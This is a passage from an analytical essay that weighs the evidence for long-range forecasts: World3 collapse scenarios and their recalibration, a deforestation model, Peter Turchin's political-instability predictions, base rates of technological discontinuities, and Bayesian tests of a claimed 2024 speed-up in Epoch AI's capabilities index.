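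An invented example shows how little we can learn from such data. Suppose one model forecasts a collapse in food per person and another forecasts a soft landing. Both start from an index of 100 in 2000, and errors in the data and models are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the two forecasts differ by d points and the data match the soft landing exactly, the likelihood ratio in favour of the soft landing is exp(d²/200).

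| Year | Collapse forecast | Soft-landing forecast | Likelihood ratio for the soft landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 109 | 110 | 1.005 |
| 2020 | 112 | 115 | 1.05 |
| 2030 | 95 | 118 | 14 |

In 2020, after two decades, the collapse and soft-landing forecasts are both within 3% of the data, so a reader should hardly shift between them. By 2030, a single figure is enough to change the reader's mind about which forecast is right.

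The same calculation applies to the six of Branderhorst's variables that have a single data series: population, births, deaths, food, welfare and ecological footprint (a measure of people's demands on nature). If the typical error is 10%, their latest values favour comprehensive technology over business as usual 2 by about 1.5 to 1. That ratio is too high because it treats the six variables as independent. A reader who started at even odds between mild decline and collapse should still be close to even odds.

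As with the 1960 equation, her figures for rates of change are more informative. In all four scenarios, food per person was falling at the end of the comparison, while actual food per person was still rising. Under business as usual, welfare was also falling and industrial output per person had almost stopped growing, but both were still rising in the data. These changes are noisy because they cover only five years and the food data ended in 2013, but they are some evidence that the model's turning points come too early.

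### Whether recalibration tests the model or protects it

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted World3 to fit newer data. They selected 35 of its parameters and had a computer vary one at a time, keep the value that gave the best fit, and repeat. They measured fit by the normalised root mean square deviation, which is the square root of the average squared gap between model and data, divided by the average of the data. They calculated this for eight variables and combined the results, giving more weight to the variables with better data.

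The combined error fell by 18%, from 0.332 under business as usual to 0.272. Industrial output and pollution fitted much better, but food and resources fitted slightly worse and the error for welfare doubled. Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116, and the share of people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, which is impossible. These values probably offset faults elsewhere in the model.

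With the new parameters, most peaks are higher than under business as usual. Food and population peak a few years later, and industrial output peaks earlier. Resource depletion causes the collapse, which comes between 2024 and 2030.

That cause depends heavily on the size of the original resource stock, which the data did not determine. When Nebel and colleagues started the search from the standard value, it ended slightly below that value. When they started from double the standard value, it ended between the two values, with a slightly better fit. They also found business as usual marginally closer to the data than business as usual 2, whereas Branderhorst had found the opposite with the same version of the model. So the data available by the early 2020s did not show which of the two collapses fit better.

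Recalibration is a sensible way to estimate something nobody can measure directly, but the data used to set the parameters cannot also confirm the model. The model has to be tested against later data with the parameters unchanged. Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a guest post on a blog, ran the recalibrated model and found that industrial output should have slumped by 2025, which had not happened. He suspected that the pandemic had distorted the data, and raised the resource stock by about a fifth to fit the world's production of motor vehicles, which moved the peak later.

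He may be right about the pandemic, but this change protected the model from a failed test. Warm also listed when industrial output peaks in earlier versions:

| Version of World3 | Peak with standard resources | Peak with doubled resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 book | 2010 | 2025 |
| 1974 technical report | about 2018 | about 2035 |
| 2004 version | about 2020 | about 2035 |
| 2023 recalibration | 2023 | not run |

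Warm's own curve puts the peak at about now. The date for standard resources has therefore moved some 15 years later while more than 50 years have passed, so the peak has not stayed the same distance ahead. To judge the delay we need probabilities, which World3 does not supply. Suppose a believer in the collapse had spread the probability of a peak evenly over the 40 years from 2011 to 2050. The believer would have given a 62.5% chance to no peak by the end of 2025, because 25 of the 40 years would remain. Someone who expected no peak at all would have given it 100%. If there was no peak by then, the likelihood ratio is 1.6 to 1 against the collapse, which is weak evidence.

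### Signs of a peak in 2025 and 2026

It is still unclear whether industrial output is near a peak. Warm reports that world vehicle production peaked in 2017 and again in 2025, and that crude oil production reached nearly equal highs in November 2018 and August 2025. China's coal production rose by about 1.7% in 2025, while German industrial production has been falling since about 2018. Vehicles are only a small part of industry, and we would expect flat production in a saturated market as well as near a peak. Warm acknowledges that the vehicle figures fit each of the three resource stocks he tried, and says that data from 2026 to 2028 should show which one fits best.

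The food and population data look worse for the model. Warm found no downturn in world cereal or meat production up to 2023, the last year in his data. For world population to peak in 2030, the gap between births and deaths, now about 8 per 1,000 people a year, would have to close in about four years, which will not happen without a disaster.

Nebel and colleagues took a fall in the UN's Human Development Index after 2019 and a rise in the world death rate in 2020 as possible early signs of the collapse. The pandemic explains both, whether or not a collapse is coming, so they are very weak evidence for one.

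### Prices, substitution and pollution

There are not yet data to test the model's collapse, so the debate is about whether its mechanism is realistic. The economist William Nordhaus complained in 1973 that not one relationship in the model came from real data. The economists Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow objected that it left out prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises. Well before the metal runs out, mining companies start looking for new deposits, manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else, and recycling becomes profitable.

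Branderhorst reports the modellers' reply that they had used historical data to choose the model's numbers, even though they had not fitted the equations statistically. She also accuses Nordhaus of judging the equations one by one and ignoring the feedbacks between them. On substitution, the modellers point out that World3 treats all resources as interchangeable, and that some scenarios have practically unlimited resources. Those scenarios still end in collapse, because industry keeps growing until pollution stops it.

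The ecologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon bet on whether five commodities would become more expensive between 1980 and 1990. Ehrlich bet that they would, and lost. As Branderhorst notes, he would have won in some other decades, and nobody from the World3 team took part. A bet on ten years of prices was a poor test of World3, whose shortages come decades later.

The economists seem to have the better case on resources. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, conceded in 2000 that fossil fuels had turned out to be more plentiful than the standard run assumed. Better technology has since opened up deposits that were once out of reach.

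Their argument is weaker on pollution. A factory owner pays for copper but usually not for the damage done by carbon dioxide, so prices won't reduce emissions unless governments tax or limit them. Branderhorst cites research by the International Monetary Fund and the OECD suggesting that no country's taxes fully reflect that damage.

That does not make the pollution collapse in World3 reliable. The model assumes that pollution at 40 times its 1970 level would shorten lives by 10%, with the harm growing faster after that. Turner's measure of pollution, the carbon dioxide added to the air since 1900, was only 2.7 times its 1970 level in 2000. Data from such low levels can't show what happens at 40 times. Branderhorst thinks the assumed harm is too small, since climate scientists expect a crisis at much lower levels. If so, the evidence for that crisis comes from climate science, not from how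 well World3 fits past data.

### The deforestation model

Bologna and Aquino (2020), in *Deforestation and world population sustainability*, did put a number on the risk. They borrowed two equations from a model of Easter Island, whose inhabitants cut down their trees:

dN/dt = rN[1 − N/(βR)]

dR/dt = r′R[1 − R/R_c] − a₀NR

N is the world's population and R is the area of forest. In the first equation, each square kilometre of forest can support β people. A small population grows at a rate r of 1% a year, and growth stops when N reaches βR. In the second equation, forest grows back at a rate of at most r′, or 0.1% a year, up to a limit R_c of 60 million km². Each person clears a fixed share a₀, about one trillionth, of the remaining forest every year.

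As people clear the forest, it can support fewer of them. The population peaks when it reaches this falling limit, then collapses. Bologna and Aquino call the peak the "no-return point". They start the model in 2000 with 40 million km² of forest. The no-return point comes 22 years later if β is 170, the value they consider most realistic, and 130 years later if β is 700.

The probability comes from a third equation, which models technology. In the model, civilisation avoids collapse only if it can use the Sun's entire energy output, which a structure called a Dyson sphere could capture, before the no-return point. Humanity now uses about 10¹³ watts and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶, so energy use would have to rise 40-trillion-fold.

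Bologna and Aquino assumed that humanity's technological level doubles every two years, like the number of transistors on a chip under Moore's law, but with random pauses. A 40-trillion-fold rise takes about 45 doublings, or 90 years without any pauses. If pauses take up half the time, the rise takes 180 years on average. The chance of success is zero with a deadline of 22 years. Success is possible but unlikely with a deadline of 130 years, and the "less than 10%" figure comes from this more favourable case.

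The low probability follows mainly from counting only a Dyson sphere as escape. Governments might protect the remaining forests, or farmers might grow more food on less land, but in the model each person clears forest at the same rate forever.

The first equation also fails a simple check. With β at 170, 40 million km² of forest can support 6.8 billion people, fewer than the 7.5 billion Bologna and Aquino gave as the current population. In this version, population grows by about 0.1% in 2000, compared with the actual 1.4%, and peaks at about 6.1 billion. With β at 700, the model does better but gives about 7.3 billion people in 2026, roughly a billion too few.

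The assumed rate of forest loss is also shaky. Bologna and Aquino took it from an estimate that people cut down 2.3 million km² of forest between 2000 and 2012, or about 190,000 km² a year. With their rounded constants, the model loses 240,000 km² in its first year. They extrapolate from 12 years of data over more than a century, and the loss per person changes only as the forest shrinks.

The result is also very sensitive to the constants. *Effect of decreasing population growth-rate on deforestation and population sustainability* (Aquino and Bologna, 2021) lets the growth rate r fall over time, as it has in reality. The chance of avoiding collapse then rose from between 10% and 20% to more than 90% with β at 700, but stayed very low with β below 600.

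Each of these figures is the chance of escape if the constants are right. To get a probability for the real world, we would have to average over the possible values of the constants. For example, someone who gave β = 700 a 25% chance and lower values a 75% chance, and who saw no chance of escape at the lower values, would get 0.25 × 90%, or about 23%. That would not be a useful estimate either, because it would still leave out every solution except the Dyson sphere.

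### Warnings that prevent what they predict

People who build models like these usually hope to be proved wrong. If their warning persuades people to act and the disaster never comes, the forecast may look mistaken because the warning worked. But someone whose forecast was simply wrong can also claim that the warning prevented the disaster.

Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will fail in the next big flood unless its owners widen the spillway. They widen it, and the dam survives the flood. The improved dam had perhaps a 95% chance of surviving if the engineer was right and a 99% chance if the engineer was wrong. The likelihood ratio is only 1.04 to 1 in favor of the engineer being wrong, so the dam's survival is almost no evidence about the warning and shouldn't count as either a failed or a successful forecast.

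Other evidence can settle whether the warning was right. For the work to have saved the dam, the owners must have finished it before the flood, and the flood must have been large enough to threaten the old dam. If similar unimproved dams failed in floods of that size, the warning was probably right. The engineer's calculations should also show the dam surviving when the only change is the wider spillway. If the dam had survived a large flood without any work, that would have been strong evidence against the engineer.

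By this test, the World3 team could not easily claim to have prevented a collapse. Turner reports that the world did not adopt the book's main recommendations, and the team acknowledged this in 2004. If industry and food production are still growing in the 2040s without such changes, the standard run will have been wrong.

Branderhorst describes a 2015 study by Pasqualino and colleagues, which found that society had invested more in pollution control, food production and services than it does in the business as usual 2 scenario. Such investment could delay a collapse in the model, which complicates the test. Putting the real investment into World3 and leaving the other parameters unchanged would show whether the model reproduces what happened. This check doesn't depend on whether the book inspired the investment, although that would matter for deciding how much good the warning did.

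Bologna and Aquino's forecast is also conditional, because it assumes that people keep clearing forest as they did at the start of the century. If people stop, the forecast of a later collapse will remain untested. But a change of policy can't explain the error in the version Bologna and Aquino considered most realistic. World population passed that version's limit of 6.8 billion by 2010, during the 12 years of forest loss they used to set up the model.

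## Peter Turchin's 2010 forecast of political instability

Unlike the collapse in World3, the unrest that Peter Turchin forecast in 2010 was due within ten years. Turchin, then at the University of Connecticut, had moved from ecology to mathematical models of history. When the journal *Nature* asked scientists for their forecasts early that year, he answered that the next decade was "likely to be a period of growing instability" in the United States and western Europe. Protests and riots became more common, and Hogg (2024), in *One of the few forecasters to predict violence and chaos in 2020*, credits him with predicting the upheavals of 2020 ten years ahead.

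The forecast specified a region and a period, but its only statement of probability was "likely". Turchin did not say how much instability would have to grow, or by which measure, and he offered no rival forecast for comparison. The period has also shifted, which makes the forecast harder to prove wrong because instability in either decade could count in its favor. In a January 2017 blog post, *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*, Turchin described the forecast as being about the 2020s, but in 2020 he assessed it as a forecast for 2010 to 2020.

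### The Political Stress Indicator

The forecast came from structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed in 1991. The theory compares revolutions to earthquakes. Pressure builds up slowly and can be measured, while the trigger, such as a police killing, is close to unpredictable. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, measure the pressure with the Political Stress Indicator, Ψ, which is the product of three components:

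Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

- **Popular immiseration:** MMP = (1/w) × (share of people living in cities) × (share aged 20 to 29). Here w is the typical worker's wage divided by GDP per person, so MMP rises when wages fall behind the economy.
- **Competition within the elite:** EMP = (1/ε) × (e/s). The elite's share of the population is e, its average income relative to GDP per person is ε, and s is the number of government jobs per person.
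- **State weakness:** SFD = (national debt/GDP) × (1 − T), where T is the share of people who trust the government.

The wage, city and age figures come from historical statistics and the census, and the debt figures from the US Treasury. The trust figures come from Pew surveys that began in 1958, so the indicator starts in that year.

Because the components are multiplied, each one amplifies the others. If all three rise by half, Ψ becomes 3.4 times as large. If two rise by half and the third falls to a tenth of its value, Ψ drops by more than three quarters. Multiplying suits a theory in which poor workers are less dangerous without ambitious leaders, and ambitious leaders fail against a solvent state that people trust. But it also assumes that a 10% rise in debt matters exactly as much as a 10% rise in the share of people living in cities.

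The three components are also less separate than they look. Turchin and Korotayev calculate the size of the elite from wages:

de/dt = μ₀(w₀ − w)/w

When w is below the level w₀, employers keep more of what workers produce, and more people rise into the elite. Elite income is whatever workers don't receive, shared among the elite, so ε = (1 − λw)/e, where λ is the share of the population in the labour force. Putting this into the second component gives

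EMP = e²/[s(1 − λw)]

If the elite doubles, EMP quadruples, but the model derives that doubling from low wages. Wages therefore drive the first two components, and someone who doubts that low wages enlarge the elite would have to discount the second.

In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, Turchin (2020) says he had a complete model by early 2010 but published the details later because the Nature article had to be very short. Readers at the time therefore couldn't check the projection. The Lexington Institute's *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?*, a commentary from the period, described his argument as based on a predictable 50-year cycle.

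### The assessment of 2020

Turchin and Korotayev tested the forecast with the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which has yearly figures for more than 200 countries. They counted anti-government demonstrations (peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people) and riots (violent clashes involving more than 100 people). They left out revolutions and purges, which are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend.

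In the United States, both counts peaked in the late 1960s, stayed low until 2010 and then rose roughly tenfold. Britain followed the same pattern, except that its earlier peak came in the 1980s. France, Italy and Spain peaked earlier at various times, but unrest rose in all three after 2010. Turchin and Korotayev concluded that the forecast had been accurate.

Turchin was right that unrest in America would rise, but it was much more peaceful than at its peak in the 1960s. Riots dominated that peak, whereas demonstrations outnumbered riots five to one after 2010.

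Turchin and Korotayev's data ended in 2018, and they finished their analysis in January 2020, before the pandemic and the murder of George Floyd. The forecast had already come true before those two events. The New Statesman (2023) wrote that Turchin "lucked out" when they coincided, which is fair only as a comment on his fame. Turchin and Korotayev say the forecast concerned the whole decade and never depended on a particular year or trigger.

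### What simpler forecasts would have said

The best evidence in Turchin's favour, which he often cites, is that extending recent trends in 2010 would have given the wrong forecast. Violent unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, and the psychologist Steven Pinker was about to publish a bestseller arguing that violence had declined in both the long and the short run.

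Other simple forecasts would have done as well as his. Unrest was so low that a return to the post-war average would have been a rise. Many people also expected trouble after the financial crisis of 2008. Anyone who knew that American violence had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970 could have added 50 years and predicted a peak around 2020. Turchin (2012), in *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010*, found two cycles in a record of 1,590 violent events.

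The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show which rivals the rise in unrest counts against.

| View held in 2010 | Chance it gives to a rise | Likelihood ratio for Turchin's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Structural-demographic theory | 80% | – |
| 50-year cycle | 80% | 1 |
| Aftermath of the financial crisis | 75% | 1.07 |
| Return to the post-war average | 65% | 1.2 |
| Continued decline | 20% | 4 |

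The outcome makes the continued decline less plausible but barely helps to choose between the other four. Turchin and Korotayev warn against forecasting by counting the years since the last outbreak, and they left the 50-year cycle out of their model. But they note that the cycle was due to peak again around 2020, so the outcome can't show whether the model or the cycle was right.

The European countries support the forecast less than they seem to. By 2020 only the United States and Britain had full models, and the British one dates from 2017, seven years after the forecast. Nobody had calculated Ψ for France, Italy or Spain. Instability also rose in all five countries at almost the same time, which is more likely if the rises had a common cause, such as the financial crisis or social media, than if pressures had built up separately in each country over decades. Turchin and Korotayev concede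 that the cases are "not truly independent". If one shock caused all five rises, they should count as about one successful prediction.

Press coverage could account for part of the increase. The archive draws on newspapers, and its compilers acknowledge that the data are biased. Turchin and Korotayev compared it with Turchin's database of American violence, and both databases showed the peak of the 1960s and the later decline. But the comparison stops in 2010, just before the rise, so it can't confirm that the rise was real. Both databases also use the New York Times, so they are not fully independent. When Turchin (2020) posted the American chart on his blog, a reader asked why it was flat around 2003, a year of huge anti-war protests. One possible reason is that a march of a million people counts as one event, just like a rally of 100. Better coverage of small protests seems unlikely to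 explain a tenfold rise by itself, but nobody has measured how much it contributed.

### Prediction and prophecy

Turchin insists that he makes scientific predictions, not prophecies. He defines a prophecy as a claim to know the future, and a scientific prediction as a way to test a theory by stating what will happen if it is correct and nothing unexpected intervenes. When asked whether he felt validated by 2020, he told VICE that the theory had been validated, "rather than me". *Fireside Friday* (2021), a history blog post, objects that he calls prediction "overrated" yet readily gives journalists forecasts.

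The distinction is reasonable, but it makes Turchin's forecasts conditional, so he has to list the exceptions beforehand. He named one in 2017, when he wrote that his forecast would no longer apply if politicians began listening to him and introduced reforms.

He also argues that forecasts can only be a supplement, because each takes a decade or more to test. The main evidence is "retrodiction", in which researchers check the theory against past events that played no part in building it. Turchin and Korotayev list about 20 such studies. But nearly all of them concern societies that fell into crisis, so they can't show how often high pressure didn't lead to a crisis.

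### The thresholds for the 2020s

Critics had asked Turchin for numbers, and in the 2017 post he gave two thresholds for a five-year period. He expected more than 100 events of political violence that each killed at least one person, and more than 5 deaths per million people. He wrote that if violence did not exceed "these thresholds by 2025", the theory was wrong.

Turchin (2026), in *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, declares the prediction fulfilled because the latest five years "just exceeded 100 events". He does not mention the second threshold. His group's own records, in Seshat's *US Political Violence Database*, show that violence fell far short of it:

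| | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 57 | 101 |
| Events with one death | 4 | 40 |
| Events with two or more deaths | 53 | 61 |
| Total deaths | 428 | 348 |
| Deaths per million people | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Deaths were a fifth of the threshold and lower than in the previous five years, so the theory failed by Turchin's own rule. He had warned that the death toll is unstable, since one large attack can dominate it, and that modern medicine saves victims who would once have died. Those are good reasons not to abandon a theory over one number, but he knew them when he set the rule. He had also taken both thresholds from the size of past peaks rather than from Ψ, so neither result is strong evidence for or against the formula.

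The event count is close to the first threshold. Two shootings, in Springfield, Missouri, and in Jacksonville, Florida, each appear twice on consecutive dates, and removing the duplicates leaves 99 events. But the database is unfinished. It lists only three riots for the summer of 2020, with five deaths, although Turchin wrote that June that more than a dozen people had been killed. A complete list would probably exceed 100 events.

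The apparent rise from 57 events to 101 is much less certain. Of the 40 events with one death, 38 come from the conflict-monitoring project ACLED, which Seshat does not cite for anything before July 2020. The entries for 2015 to 2019 come mostly from lists of mass killings, which leave out attacks with a single victim. The change of source could therefore account for most of the increase.

The definition is also very broad. The database classes 84 of the 101 events as terrorism, a category that includes shootings in schools and workplaces. In 2017 a reader of Turchin's blog extended the trend in mass shootings and projected about 70 every five years. That would supply most of the events needed to reach the threshold, and the projection used no theory about elites. Turchin now calls the dominance of individual attackers "an interesting new observation", though in 2017 he described political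 instability as group-based violence. The Cato Institute's narrower count, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *The Numbers Regarding Political Violence in the US*, is 81 politically motivated murders from 2020 to September 2025.

Other measures do support a rise in political violence. A Bloomberg analysis reported by Carrier Management (2025) found more assassinations and attempts on politicians in the past five years than in any other five-year period since records began in the 1960s. *Political Violence Overview 2026* (Kleinfeld, 2026) cites a 34.5% increase in terrorism and targeted violence from the first eight months of 2024 to the same months of 2025. But political violence is still well below its level in the worst periods of American history. The Stimson Center's *Is America Headed for Revolution?* (2025) reports that Turchin's database has seven assassinations for 2020 to 2024, which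 is more than at the 1960s peak but about half as many as in the late 1860s.

### How past crises ended

Unrest can rise without a society collapsing. In 2024, Turchin said the open question was whether the United States would have a "macro-violence outbreak", such as a civil war or political collapse. By October 2025, he was writing in *The Structural-Demographic State of America* (Turchin, 2025) that the country was "now in revolution". A year later, it had not had a civil war, and its government still functioned.

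Turchin's group has collected past crises, from the Bronze Age to the early 20th century, to see how they ended. Hoyer, Holder and colleagues studied 168 of them in *All Crises are Unhappy in their Own Way* (2024). The median crisis lasted 22 years, according to a summary by the researcher Florian Ulrich Jehn. About half involved a civil war and about 5% some kind of collapse. Jehn adds in *What Factors Allow Societies to Survive a Crisis* that reforms followed 65% of the crises with a revolution and 23% of those without one.

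Turchin's 2023 book *End Times* gives grimmer figures. As reported in Dissident Voice's *Ages in Turmoil* (2025), 75% of crises ended in revolution, civil war or both, and 60% ended the state. The 60% and the 5% can both be right, because a state can be conquered or break up while most of its people live on under new rulers. Anyone who quotes a base rate for "collapse" from this work should say which of the two they mean.

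Neither figure is the chance that today's United States will collapse. Historians suggested the cases and are more likely to remember crises that ended badly. The rates also apply only to societies already in a crisis of this kind. If there were a 40% chance that the present unrest is such a crisis, the chance of civil war would be 0.4 × 50%, or 20%, and of collapse 0.4 × 5%, or 2%. The 40% is invented, and the real number can't be estimated from the database because it leaves out tense periods that didn't lead to a crisis. In *Crises Averted*, Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2025) have begun to study societies that escaped through reform, but a few chosen successes don't give a rate either.

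Turchin plans to build models for twelve present-day countries and publish their predictions for the coming decades. Turchin and Hoyer (2023), in *Empirically Testing and Refining Structural Demographic Theory*, expect the theory "to fail in many ways" and want to compare its causes of unrest with those proposed in other theories. Ψ should rise in some of these countries and stay flat or fall in others. If unrest grows only where Ψ rises, a common shock would be a poor explanation, and the theory would have passed a test that the 2010 forecast could not provide.

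## How often technological trends break, and how to weigh a claimed break

Turchin's 2010 forecast depended on a long decline in American unrest coming to an end. Many forecasts of transformative AI depend on a similar claim, that AI progress has recently sped up or is about to. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know how often trends in technology break, and how much data it takes to tell a real break from noise.

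A trend can break through a jump, a one-off step after which the old rate of growth may resume, or through a lasting change in its rate of growth. The two can look identical at first but lead to very different results years later, as a bonus and a pay rise do.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

The most thorough search for jumps is *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which the research group AI Impacts published in 2015 and kept extending until 2020. It measures a jump by how many years ahead of the old trend it puts a metric. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump puts the metric 95 years ahead.

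AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years of progress moderate and anything above that large. Many large jumps occurred in trends too patchy to extrapolate with confidence. AI Impacts therefore called a jump "robust" only if it judged that the jump clearly departed from an established trend.

Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Those 11 further doublings would have taken some 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts calculates about 7,000 years.

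The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, raised the record crossing speed by as much as 351 years of progress at the previous rate would have. It averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years, but their speed didn't count towards this record until one could fly the whole distance. Someone who had followed the range and speed of aircraft separately could have seen the jump coming.

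The size of a jump also depends on the curve chosen for the old trend. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend like the one von Foerster fitted to population.

### From 38 trends to a base rate

Of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps. On average, a trend had about a one in a thousand chance of such a jump in any year. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in image recognition from 2010 to 2012, had a jump of ten years or more.

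Large robust jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends studied, or 32%, but the share among all technological trends could be much lower. AI Impacts (2019) explains that the researchers asked the public for examples of abrupt progress, offered a bounty for them and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. Suppose 40 of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and the researchers hear about half of those but only one in 20 of the rest. Their sample would contain 20 trends with a large jump and 48 without, so the share would be 29% in the sample but only 4% among all 1,000 trends.

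AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The figures could also be too low, because the researchers examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

An independent forecaster tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't looking for abrupt progress. He judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had a big discontinuity, and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 8%. For technologies with a big discontinuity, he put the chance of one at about 1% a year, five times AI Impacts' figure for trends with at least one large robust jump. He raised the 8% to about 30% for AI, based on his general forecasting experience.

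An AI Impacts researcher replied that some of the 50 categories were very broad. "Robotics" contains many technologies, and a big discontinuity in any of them could count. If each technology has a 2% chance of one and a category contains 14 technologies, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%. The forecaster then sorted his list into broad and narrow categories and found big discontinuities in 24% of each, which counts somewhat against the objection. But he did the sorting, like most of the survey, by intuition, and the sample was small.

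For a single, well-measured metric, 0.1% to 1% a year seems a reasonable starting estimate for the chance of a large jump. Changes in the growth rate are probably more common. In 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends, the growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, jumped in 1987 by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. A jump is therefore a reason to take seriously the possibility that faster growth will follow.

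### Comparing three explanations

Suppose an index of some technology has been rising steadily for years. Then something new comes along, and the next three measurements, at six-month intervals, are 4, 5 and 10 points above the old trend. The trend may be unchanged and the measurements noisy, the index may have jumped once by 6 points, or it may now be growing by 6 more points a year than before.

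The first step is to give each explanation a prior probability, say 90% for an unchanged trend and 5% for each kind of break.

The second step is to work out how probable the data are under each explanation. If measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, the likelihood is proportional to

exp(−S/2σ²)

where S is the sum of the squared differences between what the explanation predicts and what was measured. The table uses a σ of 3 points. A likelihood of 1 would mean a perfect fit.

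| | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | S | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured points above old trend | 4 | 5 | 10 | – | – |
| Unchanged trend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 141 | 0.0004 |
| Jump of 6 points | 6 | 6 | 6 | 21 | 0.31 |
| Rate higher by 6 points a year | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0.85 |

The third step is to multiply each prior by its likelihood and rescale the three products to add up to 100%. The probability of an unchanged trend falls from 90% to 0.6%, while the probability of a jump rises to 27% and that of a change of rate to 73%. So the data almost rule out noise but leave real doubt about which kind of break occurred.

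These results depend heavily on the prior and on the noise:

| Prior for unchanged trend | Noise (σ) | Unchanged trend | Jump | Change of rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 points | 0.6% | 27% | 73% |
| 99% | 3 points | 6% | 25% | 68% |
| 90% | 6 points | 60% | 18% | 23% |
| 99% | 6 points | 94% | 3% | 3% |

With precise measurements, even someone who began 99% confident that the old trend still held should abandon that view. If the noise is twice as large, the same person should barely change their mind. Two people can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same graph shows a break, and discussing the measurement error would help them more than discussing the technology.

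Waiting is the easiest way to tell a jump from a change of rate. After one year, both predict a value 6 points above the old trend, so a measurement then can't separate them. After three years, the jump predicts 6 points and the change of rate predicts 18. A single measurement of 18 would favour the change of rate by exp(12²/18), or about 3,000 to 1.

### Paying for the search

The example overstated the evidence for the two breaks, because it assumed that somebody had specified their sizes and date in advance. In practice, analysts usually look at the data first and then choose the break that fits best. A line with a kink always fits at least as well as a straight one, since the kink can be set to zero, so a better fit alone doesn't show that the trend broke.

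The correction is to average the likelihood over every value that seemed possible beforehand, instead of using only the best-fitting one. Suppose the jump could have been anything from 0 to 20 points, and the increase in the rate anything from 0 to 20 points a year. Most of those values fit the data badly, so averaging lowers the likelihood from 0.31 to 0.07 for the jump and from 0.85 to 0.17 for the change of rate.

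The prior probability of a break also has to be divided among the dates when it could have happened. If the break was equally likely in each of ten half-years and the data fit only one of them, that date gets a tenth of the prior. Neighbouring dates usually fit almost as well as the best one, so the actual reduction tends to be less than tenfold.

Checking many metrics also makes it more likely that one will seem to have broken by chance. If each of 20 independent metrics has no break but a 5% chance of seeming to have one, the chance that at least one seems to have broken is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the analyst in the example expected a break in just one of four metrics, without knowing which, each metric would get a quarter of the prior for a break.

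| Corrections applied so far | Unchanged trend | Jump | Change of rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 27% | 73% |
| Size not known in advance | 3% | 28% | 69% |
| Date not known either (ten half-years) | 23% | 22% | 55% |
| Metric not known either (four metrics) | 56% | 13% | 31% |

The measurements are the same in every row, but a break that looked nearly certain becomes less than 50% likely once we count all the places where the analyst might have found one. If the claim is instead that progress has sped up everywhere, all four metrics should show it, and each one that doesn't is evidence against the claim.

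Analysts who don't want to specify all these priors often use a shortcut that adds a fixed penalty for each parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 per parameter to −2 times the logarithm of the likelihood. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the 2 per parameter with the logarithm of the number of data points. For both, a lower total is better.

### The 2024 change in Epoch AI's index

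The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts AI models on a single scale by combining their results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's result from its index score. Researchers can then compare models released years apart, even when the older tests have become too easy to be useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic has its own version, which METR used in a report of 5 November 2026 on the pace of AI research, according to the website Globaia.

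Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. It fits one straight line to the records, and then two lines that meet at a break. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, an increase of about 85% (rounded up to 90% in the headline). The 90% interval for the new rate is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old rate.

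The two lines have two extra parameters, which AIC and BIC penalize. The published values imply that, before any penalty, the data are about 100 times as probable under two lines as under one. The AIC penalty cuts this ratio to 13.5, and the BIC penalty cuts it to 5.7. When the researchers redrew the records at random, with replacement, the two lines still had the better BIC about 80% of the time.

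They tried 5,000 possible break dates, but with only 17 records most of those dates are near-duplicates, so the search is less of a problem than it would be with 5,000 distinct dates. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, nearly half of the period they searched. Spreading the prior evenly over the whole search period would divide the likelihood by about three, and BIC already divides it by about four (the square root of 17) to account for the date. BIC wasn't designed for break dates, which mean nothing if there is no break, so the ratio of 5.7 is only a rough guide.

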